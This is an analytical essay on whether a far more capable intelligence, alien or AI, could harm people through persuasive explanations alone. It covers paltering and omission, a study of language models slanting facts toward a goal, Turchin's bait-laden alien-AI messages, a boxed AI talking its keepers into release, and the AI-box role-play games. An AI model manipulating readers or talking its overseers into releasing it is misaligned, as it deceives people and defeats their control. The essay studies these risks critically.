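# Persuasive explanations from a superior intelligence as a means of manipulation

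## How can an explanation do harm if nothing is executed?

A superior intelligence, meaning a mind or machine far more capable than the people it writes to, might be able to harm them with an explanation alone. Researchers have considered this possibility in both SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing damage. Most SETI is passive, meaning that astronomers scan the sky for signals that nature would not produce but do not transmit any themselves. Both fields have to deal with people receiving something that looks very useful from a source much cleverer than they are.

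*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) gives a reason to assume that aliens would be cleverer than humans. We have had radio for only about a century, and any civilisation able to contact Earth has probably had its technology for much longer. AI is a more immediate case, because language models already write programs and technical plans for people who cannot always check the result.

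In either case the message may have two parts. The *design* is instructions for making something, such as a machine, a molecule or a program. The *rationale* is the accompanying explanation of what the thing does, why it works and why people should build it. *Execution* means running a program from the sender or building its design. An obvious precaution is to read the whole message without executing any of it.

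### Three routes to harm

A message that arrives as data can attack the computers that read it. They have to store, decompress and display it, and malicious code hidden in it could start running before anyone has made a choice. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) points out that even the typesetting language TeX is a full programming language, but grants that a message on paper could do harm only through its meaning.

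A message can also do harm when someone runs a program or builds a device from it. The sender may have planned the harm or misjudged conditions on Earth.

Lastly, the text can convince people to make a bad choice and act on it, even if their computers are clean and no code from the sender has run.

Reading the message on paper and building nothing prevents both an attack on the machine and the creation of a dangerous product, for as long as the policy lasts. But the people who keep to the policy also read the rationale, which gives them reasons to drop it. The text acts by influencing their decision to build, so persuasion usually does its damage through execution. Baum and colleagues combined persuasion and execution when they described a malicious broadcast that draws humans into a "seemingly benign but ultimately destructive course of action", such as constructing a dangerous device. They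 listed this separately from a message that damages technology the way a computer virus does.

There are exceptions. Baum and colleagues also considered contact that demoralises a whole society without any device. A text might also persuade its readers to reply when they should not.

### The power plant

Suppose astronomers record a long transmission and, after years of work, decode it as plans for a power plant, with a rationale of several thousand pages. (An engineering firm might get the same package from an AI.) The rationale covers the physical process, the materials, the expected output, the waste, and the case for building many plants soon. Physicists can check much of this by redoing the derivations, looking for violations of energy conservation, and testing components on a bench. But they cannot check what the by-products will do to groundwater after ten thousand plants have run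 for eighty years, so on that question they have only the sender's arguments.

The example closely resembles *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an online essay on AI safety in which a person asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that will run in a garage. The generator works as advertised, and its owner puts the plans online without thinking to ask whether the design converts easily into a bomb. It does, and the model would have answered truthfully, but by now everyone has the plans. Two of the essay's conclusions also apply to the power plant: people cannot take back information once they have shared it, and they do not know which questions to ask about a design they do not understand. One commenter objected that the story is about dangerous technology in too many hands, not about an AI with the wrong aims. That seems fair, and it makes the example more useful, since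 the harm in it requires neither a lie nor ill will. Unlike the garage generator, the received power plant comes with a long text arguing for its construction.

The explanation could influence more than whether the recipients build. They also decide how much to test first, and if the explanation includes a list of recommended tests, they may run only those. They decide whom to tell. A government might keep the plans secret, pass them to a few laboratories or publish them, and publication can't be undone. They also decide how fast to go from one plant to a thousand. A committee that would reject "build ten thousand at once" might well accept an argument that a five-year trial is long enough. If the harm takes eighty years to appear, the trial would miss it, and a hostile sender would need no larger concession.

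Engineers cannot simply discard the rationale and keep the plans, because plans alone are nearly useless. They may be unable to tell from drawings of an unfamiliar machine whether it makes electricity or a pathogen. If they do not know what a part is for, they cannot judge whether a substitute made from local steel will work, or which faults would be dangerous. They could find out by building the machine and switching it on, but they wanted to assess it before taking that step. They need the rationale to judge the design, but it is also the sender's best means of influencing their judgement. How much a convincing rationale should reassure them depends on how likely the sender would be to write the same text for a harmful machine.

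### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) divides it by method. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, doesn't hide the persuader's goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion differs from all of these because it works by restricting a person's options. Baum and colleagues wrote that a message "coerces" humans into building a device, but by these definitions that is the wrong verb, because a sender many light years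 away cannot restrict its readers' options without a credible threat.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Read literally, "bypassing reason" covers subliminal advertising and hypnosis but misses most everyday manipulation. Pressure includes nagging and emotional blackmail, which are hard to apply through a technical document from a stranger. The trickery account fits persuasive explanations best. It holds that the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or, in Robert Noggle's version, too much attention to matters that are less relevant to the choice.

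For judging a written rationale, it is enough to define *manipulation* more plainly, as influence that works by distorting, withholding or arranging information so that the reader decides less well. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) uses nearly this wording, adapted from Akbulut and colleagues, and applies it to a model's output without any claim about the model's intentions. Akbulut and colleagues do require the manipulator to act deliberately. The version without intent is easier to use for an alien author, or an AI whose aims nobody can inspect, because readers can compare a text with the facts they have but cannot examine the author's mind. Its drawback is that some merely ignorant or clumsy explanations will also count as manipulation.

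Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always wrongs its target because it subverts the target's own deliberation, but it leaves the target worse off only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad. A bad outcome can also occur without manipulation. For example, a sender could write a frank and complete rationale but be mistaken about Earth's groundwater. Recipients who acted on it would end up with poisoned wells even though no one had manipulated them.

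### Misleading with true sentences

The simplest way to mislead without saying anything false is to leave something out. The sender describes the plant's output and low cost but omits the by-product. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives exact conditions for one form of this, called rational manipulation. The persuader argues for a thesis she sincerely believes. She knows a fact that her listener would probably count against it and deliberately withholds it for that reason, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this of her.

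The persuader has to be sincere, so the definition fits a sender who thinks the power plant is good for humanity and hides the by-product because humans would fuss about it. A sender who knows the plant is a disaster is insincere, and is practicing a cruder kind of deception. The definition also leaves out readers who expect a one-sided case, as customers do from a salesman, because they know to look elsewhere for the rest of the story, though readers of an alien message may have nowhere else to look. Breakey excuses a speaker who runs out of time before reaching the awkward facts, but the excuse weakens as the communication gets longer, and a message of several thousand pages has room for a paragraph on groundwater. A fact that the persuader buries in the fine print in order to hide it still counts as suppressed.

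Breakey does not count emphasis or framing as rational manipulation, since everyone has to put some points first, but they can qualify under the broader definition. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as actively using truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, as distinct from passively leaving something out. For example, under the heading "Waste", the sender might truthfully state that the plant emits no carbon dioxide and no radiation, and many readers would conclude that the waste is harmless.

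Framing changes how people respond to a fact without changing the fact itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures describe the same operation. Some philosophers argue that a surgeon has to frame the number one way or the other, so choosing the helpful framing is not manipulation. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man in a packed subway car who cannot avoid bumping into people and uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

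Language models already slant true facts in this way when they have a goal. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution informs someone who faces a decision, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once with an institutional goal such as higher enrolment. No instruction asked for deception. The goal had almost no effect on which facts the models included: the largest shift works out at roughly one statement in eleven summaries. Order and wording moved more. The share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, and all twelve shifted towards wording that suited the goal. (Writing "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900 would be an instance.)

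JANUS measures texts and did not test them on readers who had a decision to make. Its low rate of omission is also less reassuring than it seems, because the models worked from six facts supplied by the researchers, who could immediately see what was missing. Whoever writes a power-plant rationale selects from everything they know, and their readers have no list to check it against.

An analysis of Facebook links that cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines during the vaccination campaign, reported by the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, offers some evidence of the effect on readers. Links that fact-checkers had not flagged, including a story about a rare death of a healthy young person after vaccination, lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for links flagged as misinformation. The flagged links were more persuasive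 per view, but the unflagged ones did more damage because people saw them hundreds of millions of times. The finding shows that a misleading truth can get past a check designed to catch lies, not that it is more persuasive than a lie. Physicists who strike every false equation from a rationale are running the same type of check.

### Fixed text or conversation

A *fixed message* is a text that cannot adapt to its reader. A radio transmission is fixed for practical purposes: fifty light years is close by galactic standards, and over that distance a question and its answer take a century. The sender has to guess every objection in advance. An AI in a chat window can see which argument failed and try another within seconds. (A transmission could include a program that converses, but somebody would have to run it, and that is execution.)

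A sender who cannot reply seems to lose some persuasive power but keep most of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with an AI to a 200-word text by the same model, using British adults and political issues. Conversation shifted opinion further, by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-4o (41% more than the text) and 3.60 for GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the text alone shifted opinion by about 7 points, which is about two thirds of the conversation's effect or more. Two other papers found a smaller gap. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that fixed and live AI arguments were about equally effective. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between formats, but it covered only eight one-shot conditions and four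 interactive ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues probably deserves the most weight because it comes from a much larger study. None of these studies tested a technical document thousands of pages long or a decision to build something.

How well the sender knows humans is a separate question from whether it can reply. An AI trained on human writing has plenty of evidence about what convinces people, which it can use in a fixed text as well as in a chat. An alien might know nothing about its readers, or quite a lot. Earth has been leaking radio and television signals for decades, and Baum and colleagues note that anyone within fifty light years could have watched the programmes. They also expect emotions and other subjective matters to be hard to convey at first, so early exchanges might be limited to mathematics. A sender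 confined to mathematics and physics could hardly flatter or frighten anyone. It could still leave out the by-product, but to do so on purpose it would have to know that the by-product is bad for creatures like its readers.

Knowledge of the individual reader seems to add little to persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a participant's prior views, and in some conditions details such as age and party, persuasion rose by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. However, every model in that comparison was trained on human writing, so the result doesn't show how poorly a sender would persuade without any exposure to human text.

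## What have SETI researchers said about messages that talk their readers into building something?

Novelists reached the idea before researchers did. In 1961, a year after Frank Drake carried out Project Ozma, the first radio search for alien signals, the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. As Keith Cooper recounts in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (2026), scientists in the serial receive plans for a computer and build it, and the computer then has them create a living woman, whom it uses to try to take over humanity. Alexey Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018), probably the most detailed study of such messages, adds that the characters distrust the senders until greed for new technology overcomes their caution. Hans Moravec described a similar scenario in *Mind Children*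 (1988), in which a program downloaded from space promises its owner new opportunities, deceives him, makes millions of copies of itself and uses the planet's resources to send itself onward. In both stories, most of the persuading happens after someone has turned on the computer or run the program.

Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) comes closer to the case of people deciding whether to build. Astronomers receive plans for a machine with hardly any rationale, and nobody knows what it is for or how it works. Some characters fear that the machine, which turns out to be a means of transport, is a weapon or the work of the devil. According to Turchin, the characters settle the matter by reasoning that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. But Hippke and Learned point out that a malicious message costs less than a fleet of battleships, so for a distant sender a message may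 well be the simpler way. The characters' reasoning also overlooks the possibility that the sender means well but is mistaken about Earth.

In the film *Species* (1995), unlike in *Contact*, aliens use a gift that the recipients can check to win trust for one that they can't. Astronomers receive instructions for making limitless fuel, which make the senders look friendly, along with alien DNA and directions for combining it with human DNA.

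### From virus to lure

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab in Illinois, was the first researcher to press the point. His paper *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) proposed that SETI signals, like samples from other planets, might need decontaminating. He worried mainly about an attack on computers. Some people had argued that the peculiarities of terrestrial computers would protect them, and Carrigan suggested ways to test that argument.

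Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, replied in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. Leech made several assumptions in the aliens' favour, including that they correctly guess that humans use binary and eight-bit bytes, and calculated the odds that a blind attack would take over a radio astronomer's computer. The sender would have to hit one of about 10<sup>8</sup> possible memory layouts and one of about 10<sup>9</sup> addresses. A single attempt would therefore have about a 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> chance of success, and sending every combination would take roughly 80 million years. The attack also needs a working program of about 800 bytes for a processor the sender has never seen, which lowers the odds to around 1 in 10<sup>2008</sup>. Leech used rough inputs and assumed that the sender guesses at random, but it is hard to imagine a correction large enough to make the attack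 feasible. The SETI League (2005), a grassroots organisation, announced that Leech, a member, had allayed the fears.

Leech had allayed only one of these fears. People who willingly build the computer that a message describes solve the compatibility problem for the sender. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) argued that if a signal worked as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it did not come from aliens, whereas a Trojan horse can include a description of the computer it needs.

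In *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com report, Carrigan says that a signal would need human help, so it would have to carry some attractive "advertisement" to enlist a host. According to Turchin, Carrigan's second paper, *Do Potential SETI Signals Need to Be Decontaminated?* (2006), extends this idea to bait that encourages people to build a dangerous device. Carrigan also thought that a message could easily be so large that its intent would not be apparent. He estimated a desktop operating system at about 1 gigabyte and an education through graduate school at 1 to 10 gigabytes. Several thousand pages of plain text take up roughly ten megabytes, so a sender who can transmit a gigabyte could include a very long argument.

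Carrigan's best-known image comes from the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. He wrote that we may have to stop our programmers' ears with wax and tie the chief astronomer to the receiving tower before she listens. The image fits persuasion better than viruses. Odysseus is won over by the song, but the rope stops him from acting on it, which is roughly the policy of reading a message and building nothing. But Odysseus stays tied only because his crew can't hear the song. If everyone has read the message, nobody unexposed to it is left to enforce the policy. Carrigan also advised people to understand the motives behind a message before reading too much of it, but it is not obvious how they could, since the message may be all they know about the sender.

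The seemingly benign project that Baum and colleagues warned of in 2011 belongs to this line of thought. They gave it one sentence in a section on unintentional harm, although the broadcaster in it is malicious. In their next example, the aliens intend no harm. They send information about their biology so that humans can protect themselves from alien diseases, but humans use it to make a disease, by accident or on purpose. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of either case and asked only for some care in analysing signals.

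### A message on paper

Hippke and Learned sorted messages by what it takes to read them. A short threat such as "We will make your sun go supernova tomorrow" could cause panic whether or not it is true. A longer text could demoralise a culture. Other messages require some decoding. In a recent puzzle for SETI enthusiasts, the message was a string of 1,902,341 bits, and the prime factors of that number gave the dimensions of a picture. Once readers work this out, they can print the picture and study it away from any computer, so only its meaning could do harm.

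Hippke and Learned say little more about that kind of harm. Their claim that decontamination is impossible concerns messages too complex to handle without a computer. They imagine a message that opens with a greeting from friends and comes with a galactic library, an AI that will learn our language and answer questions. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity. They ask whether, if the cure consists of blueprints for nanobots, we should build and release them without understanding how they work. This is the same problem as the power plant, except that a running program makes the proposal. They expect the AI to persuade or trick its keepers eventually, and cite work on the "AI box", the idea of confining a dangerous AI to a text channel.

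They also argue that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will eventually get out. This is true if the chance stays constant. At 1% a year, for example, the chance of an escape within a century is 63%. But the AI may never escape if its keepers get better at containing it. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. Their more modest conclusion, that no quarantine is certain to work, is still correct.

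They say that a risk-averse recipient would have to destroy a complex message. But despite their paper's title, they "strongly encourage" people to read it, and they think the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They also recommend that humanity's own transmissions contain no code, only material such as a plain-text encyclopaedia, pictures and music in a simple format. This would protect the recipients' computers, but bad arguments in the text could still mislead the recipients.

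### Turchin's five parts

According to Turchin, a message designed to take over its recipients would probably contain a beacon, an introduction to the alien language, bait, blueprints for a simple computer, and a program to run on it.

The beacon is something so plainly artificial that astronomers cannot ignore it, such as a star enclosed in a shell of energy collectors. A weaker transmitter nearby sends the message. At 100 bits a second, it could send more than a gigabit in a year and then repeat it, so that recipients could fill gaps and correct errors caused by noise.

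The language lesson begins with pictures, sent line by line like early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Turchin chooses pictures because eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, so creatures able to build a radio receiver can probably make sense of a flat image. The sender shows transistors, capacitors and resistors next to a symbol for each. The recipients should recognise these parts because they needed them to build the receiver.

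The sender can use those symbols to draw a computer, which can be extremely simple. A Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer, needs six commands by Turchin's count and a few tens of transistors, and it can in principle run a program of any complexity, though slowly. The receivers wouldn't have to build one, since an ordinary computer can simulate it at great speed. The sender then transmits the program, perhaps on a separate frequency.

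Turchin describes four kinds of bait, the part of the rationale that explains why people should build what the message describes. In the first, the senders offer aid. They admit that the program is an AI but lie about its goals, presenting it as a gift that will solve humanity's medical and energy problems. In the second, they promise power over the other recipients, who then race one another and skip their precautions. In the third, they warn of a common threat, such as an enemy civilisation, and invite humanity to join a Galactic Alliance, which requires building an installation from the enclosed plans. In the fourth, they offer access to a galactic network, for which we would need a more powerful receiver with computers in it.

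Turchin concedes that any of these offers might be true, though an impostor could send the same words as an honest donor.

He also gives an argument for accepting. Suppose that 99% of civilisations at our stage die out, and that running the alien program has a 50% chance of saving us and a 50% chance of killing us. Running it then raises our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on both estimates. A sender who uses the common-threat bait would willingly supply the 99% figure, and one who offers aid would supply the 50% figure.

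### Is the program the only part that matters?

Turchin calls the program the most important part of the message and "the only one required" for an attack. He says the rest is there to explain that it is a program, convince us to run it, and tell us what hardware it needs. Without the rest, the attack would work only if people noticed the program, recognised it, worked out what machine it was for, and ran it without being asked. Turchin argues that this could happen, because code for a very simple machine would be easy to recognise, and if tens of thousands of people had a copy, one of them would run it out of curiosity.

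That is quite plausible for software, which takes only an evening and a laptop to try. It is much less plausible for the power plant. Few people could build one out of curiosity, because someone would have to give investors, regulators and several thousand workers a reason to take part.

A message can also be dangerous without containing a program. Turchin gives the example of a message that recommends quickly compressing 10 kg of plutonium, which would have consequences for the whole planet. The only reason the message offers is that this would provide a new source of energy. He thinks such messages are less likely than ones that make their readers retransmit them, because those multiply, while a message that destroys its readers leaves nobody to pass it on.

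But Turchin had already described a way round this in an earlier version, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*. In his example, the senders warn of a threat and ask the recipients to do certain experiments with a particle accelerator, but first to forward the message to the rest of the galaxy, like a chain letter. Such a message could spread by persuasion alone, even if every civilisation that obeyed it perished. So Turchin is right about the attack he defines, in which an AI takes control and retransmits itself, but not about harmful messages in general.

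*How Not to Download a Sinister Alien A.I.* (2010), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, objects that engineers would have to be extremely gullible to miss the point where the plans became vague or contradicted the device's stated purpose. Good engineers probably would catch a clumsy fraud. But if the plans were precise and described a real power plant, without mentioning one of its by-products, engineers would find no such vagueness or contradiction.

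### Many readers and rival states

In Turchin's earlier version, the main threat is the number of people who receive the message, and the bait is secondary. His first argument concerns the least cautious reader. If a thousand groups have the message and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten thousand groups, it is above 99.99%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real groups would not be independent, because they would read one another's warnings. The bait can therefore be poor, since it has to convince only one of the groups that hold the message.

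How much this matters depends on what a single group can do. One person can run a program, and one laboratory can make a molecule. In the television series *Pluribus*, scientists doom nearly everyone by building an RNA-based virus from instructions in a signal. No private enthusiast could build a thousand power plants. Only governments and big companies could take on a project that large, and there are few of them.

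Turchin's other argument is about governments. Suppose the world learns that country A has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy and is deciphering it. Other countries, afraid of missing a strategic advantage, point telescopes at Andromeda and find an offer of enormous power. Country A swears not to run the program in the message and begs the others not to run it either, but they take this as a sign that it has already gained something and wants to keep it. Each country may run the program even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

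Rivalry between states helps the sender in a way that curiosity does not, because the sender only has to convince a government that a rival might build the design first, not that the design is safe. States can also afford power plants. Cooper, who doesn't consider SETI dangerous, likewise thinks the greatest risk may come from people fighting over or hoarding what they receive.

Neither argument is backed by data, and both seem like Cold War analogies. Turchin himself concludes that the conditions for a successful attack are not very likely and that the risk "may be regarded as minor", though such an attack could cause human extinction.

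### Would anyone understand it?

These worries all assume that people could read the message. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute who has been answering them since Carrigan first raised them, thinks people probably could not. Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, compares receiving a real alien message to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi receiving a digital television signal. He adds that aliens more than 40 light years away could not yet know that humans have personal computers, and that those more than 80 light years away could not yet know about computers at all.

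Shostak also argues that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo", though he allowed in 2003 that searches for laser flashes could record a message more easily. This is true of the search but offers little protection after a confirmed detection, because astronomers would first want equipment that can record the content. His other argument is that advanced aliens would have no use for us, any more than modern humans would threaten Neanderthals with nuclear war to get their cars washed. That makes extortion less likely, but it doesn't address the risk from a generous sender who makes a mistake.

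The most serious objection is that such a message might be unintelligible, and this is a stronger objection to persuasion than to decoding. A sender offering a cure has to know that its readers get ill and would rather not, and one offering power over rivals has to know that they have rivals. A picture can show a machine beside a brightly lit city, but it is much harder to draw a promise, or the difference between "this will happen" and "this would happen if you built it". Human scripts also give reason for doubt. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley, in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), use the Maya as one analogue for deciphering messages from a distance. Scholars could read Maya numbers and dates for decades before they could read the sentences around them, even though the writers were human and their descendants still spoke related languages.

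One reply is that the sender can start with mathematics and pictures. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language meant to be learnable by aliens from the messages themselves, starting with arithmetic. Baum and colleagues accept that communication might fail completely, but they also suggest that a civilisation broadcasting to a general audience may be much better than we are at crossing cultural barriers. This reply doesn't depend on anyone running anything in the message. But a sender who started this way could convey physics and circuit diagrams long before arguments about what humanity should do.

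That might be enough for some designs. People already want cheap energy, so a sender who managed to convey "this machine produces this much power" could leave readers to supply the rest of the rationale, as the characters in *Contact* more or less do.

Other schemes for making a message intelligible have recipients run a program early on. CosmicOS, a message format that Turchin cites, has only four symbols, and its designers meant recipients to understand it mainly by executing it as a program. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) points out that any program reduces to a small set of basic operations, so whoever understands those can build an interpreter for programs of any complexity. This explains how a complicated alien program could run on Earth, but it doesn't help a sender whose readers will not run one.

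Turchin argues that selection could produce such a message. A civilisation taken over by one would put much of its energy into sending copies. He estimates that it would transmit about ten million times as much as a healthy civilisation, so we would be equally likely to hear from either kind if the galaxy held ten million healthy civilisations and one that had been taken over. If civilisations are about 100 million light years apart and the first appeared 5 billion years ago, there has been time for some 50 rounds of copying. The message that reaches us might then have already worked on many species, and its author would not need to have known about ours. This argument requires that civilisations are numerous, that copies vary, and that what convinces one species tends to convince the next, and we have no evidence for any of these. In Turchin's main scenario, every past success also involved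 someone running the program, so selection would favour capable programs with just enough persuasion to get someone to run them. Only something like the chain letter would be selected for its arguments alone.

The most convincing reply to the objection is that the sender could transmit a program that learns about its readers after it arrives, as Moravec's program and the AI in Hippke and Learned's galactic library do. Such a program could study human language, find out what people want and adjust its offers accordingly. This answers the objection completely, but it works only if the recipients run the program.

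Recipients who don't run anything they receive therefore have much less to fear from an alien's persuasion than these scenarios suggest. The remaining risk is a design that people find attractive without much argument. The objection doesn't apply to a language model, because it learned to write from human text.

### What astronomers have agreed to do

The International Academy of Astronautics, whose SETI committee has looked after the field's post-detection principles since 1989, has replaced its 2010 text with the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. In its press release, the Academy calls this the first major overhaul in over 15 years and says it involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The drafters had invited roughly that many people to comment on the August 2025 version, and Garrett, Denning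 and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that 30 of them answered the main survey.

The principles strongly favour openness. Discoverers need not disclose their checks until they have confirmed a detection. After that they should promptly report it "in a full, complete and open manner" to the public, the scientific community and the Secretary General of the United Nations. Their report should go through peer review and include the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should keep all the data in at least two places in different parts of the world and make them available to the scientific community. They should not reply until international consultations on the matter have taken place through the United Nations and similar bodies.

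The declaration contains nothing about quarantine, about running a program found in a message, or about following its instructions. It does call for "precautionary protocols", but in a passage about protecting the evidence of a detection, alongside tamper-proof records. Michael Garrett, who led the revision and now chairs the committee, told Cooper in January 2026 that the concern about Trojan horses is legitimate and that the new principles do not expressly address it. He thought that the rules on safe and resilient data handling would reduce the risk indirectly. They may help a little against malicious code. They do nothing about persuasion, since they guard the data against loss while the neighbouring rules spread them as widely as possible, which is the situation that worries Turchin. (Publication also brings in more people who might find the flaw.)

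Under the principles, astronomers should wait for international consultation before they send a reply, which may take centuries to arrive. There is no equivalent rule for building a machine that could do harm as soon as it is switched on, which seems odd. In 2018, Turchin had proposed that no one should follow instructions in a SETI message, run a program from it or build a mechanism it describes. He also wanted to keep the signal's content and source secret and to postpone SETI itself, proposals that are harder to win support for.

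Even a rule against building would be voluntary. Garrett and colleagues describe the principles as the collective responsibility of the SETI community and decided against asking institutions to sign them. An energy company or a defence ministry with a copy of the plans would have no obligation to follow the rule. The preamble says the Academy will add best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct, so astronomers at least could still adopt such a rule without reopening the declaration.

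## What do the AI-box role-plays show?

Hippke and Learned expected an AI held on the Moon to win over its keepers eventually. Since 2002, a few dozen people have acted out a similar confrontation in the AI-box game. One player pretends to be a superintelligent AI confined to a computer, and another plays the *gatekeeper*, who decides whether to release it. The players only exchange typed messages, and no program from the AI ever runs, so the AI can get out only through what it writes to the gatekeeper.

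Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the game after having the same argument many times. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list post, presents that argument as a dialogue. One person wants to keep AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until it has convinced them that it is safe. The other replies that the hardware hardly matters, because humans are not secure and a much better mind would make them want to let it out. The first person finds this absurd, since anyone can just say no. They agree to test it with at least two hours of private chat, and the gatekeeper gets $10 if the AI is still in the box at the end.

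Yudkowsky wanted a win to prove something narrow. *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a reply to a sceptic on the same list, explains that the game is aimed at people who say they can't imagine anything, even from a superhuman AI, that could convince them against their will. If a human convinces them in an evening, their failure to imagine it was a poor guide to whether it could happen.

### The rules

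The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol that later players have mostly used or adapted. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but must not bribe or threaten the other person in real life. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can resist in any way, including by being illogical, flatly refusing or stepping out of character. The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

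A single gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult real friends during the game. The players can agree in advance on an exotic backstory, such as an AI decoded from an interstellar signal, one of Yudkowsky's examples. Afterwards they may reveal the outcome, but nothing else unless both consent.

### Who got out

Yudkowsky won both of the games he played in 2002. In 2008 he reported playing three more, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He first checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

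Other people have also played the game, with mixed results. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the discussion forum LessWrong, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, from September 2013, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, after a loss as the AI in January. Three weeks later, Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reported two more losses as the AI. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a win and includes much of the log. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

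| AI player | Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | AI released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 on the same terms | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | By 2008 | High; exact sum unpublished | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Two others | By 2008 | High; exact sums unpublished | No (both games) |
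| Justin Corwin | 26 people | Not stated | Not stated | Often |
| Tuxedage | A LessWrong user | January 2013 | Not stated | No |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | September 2013 | Not stated | No |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | September 2013 | Not stated | Yes |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 in total if released | No |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | September 2013 | Same as for Alexei | No |
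| A LessWrong user | Anonymous | 2013 or later | None mentioned | No, but its nanobots were |
| pinkgothic | A friend from online role-play | 2015 | None mentioned | Yes |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | 2022 | None | No |
| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | None | Yes |

Without Corwin's games, the AI was released in six of fourteen games. This is a poor estimate of the success rate, because probably no one has kept a full count of the games. Even Tuxedage, a keen player, gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, which is one more win than the table shows for him. In September 2013 he also believed that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, although Corwin had won too.

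The unreported games are probably gatekeeper wins, because nobody finds those surprising. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Another described winning "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. People willing to play the AI are also scarce, though plenty volunteer to be gatekeeper. Both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found playing the AI so unpleasant that they wanted to give it up.

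Selective reporting makes the win rate unreliable, but a single genuine win is still useful evidence. Yudkowsky was challenging the belief that no words could change a determined person's mind, and one such win is enough to show that some people who believe this about themselves are wrong. pinkgothic's gatekeeper put the AI's chances at 0% and then let it out. Datawitch at first dismissed the invitation to play because losing seemed impossible.

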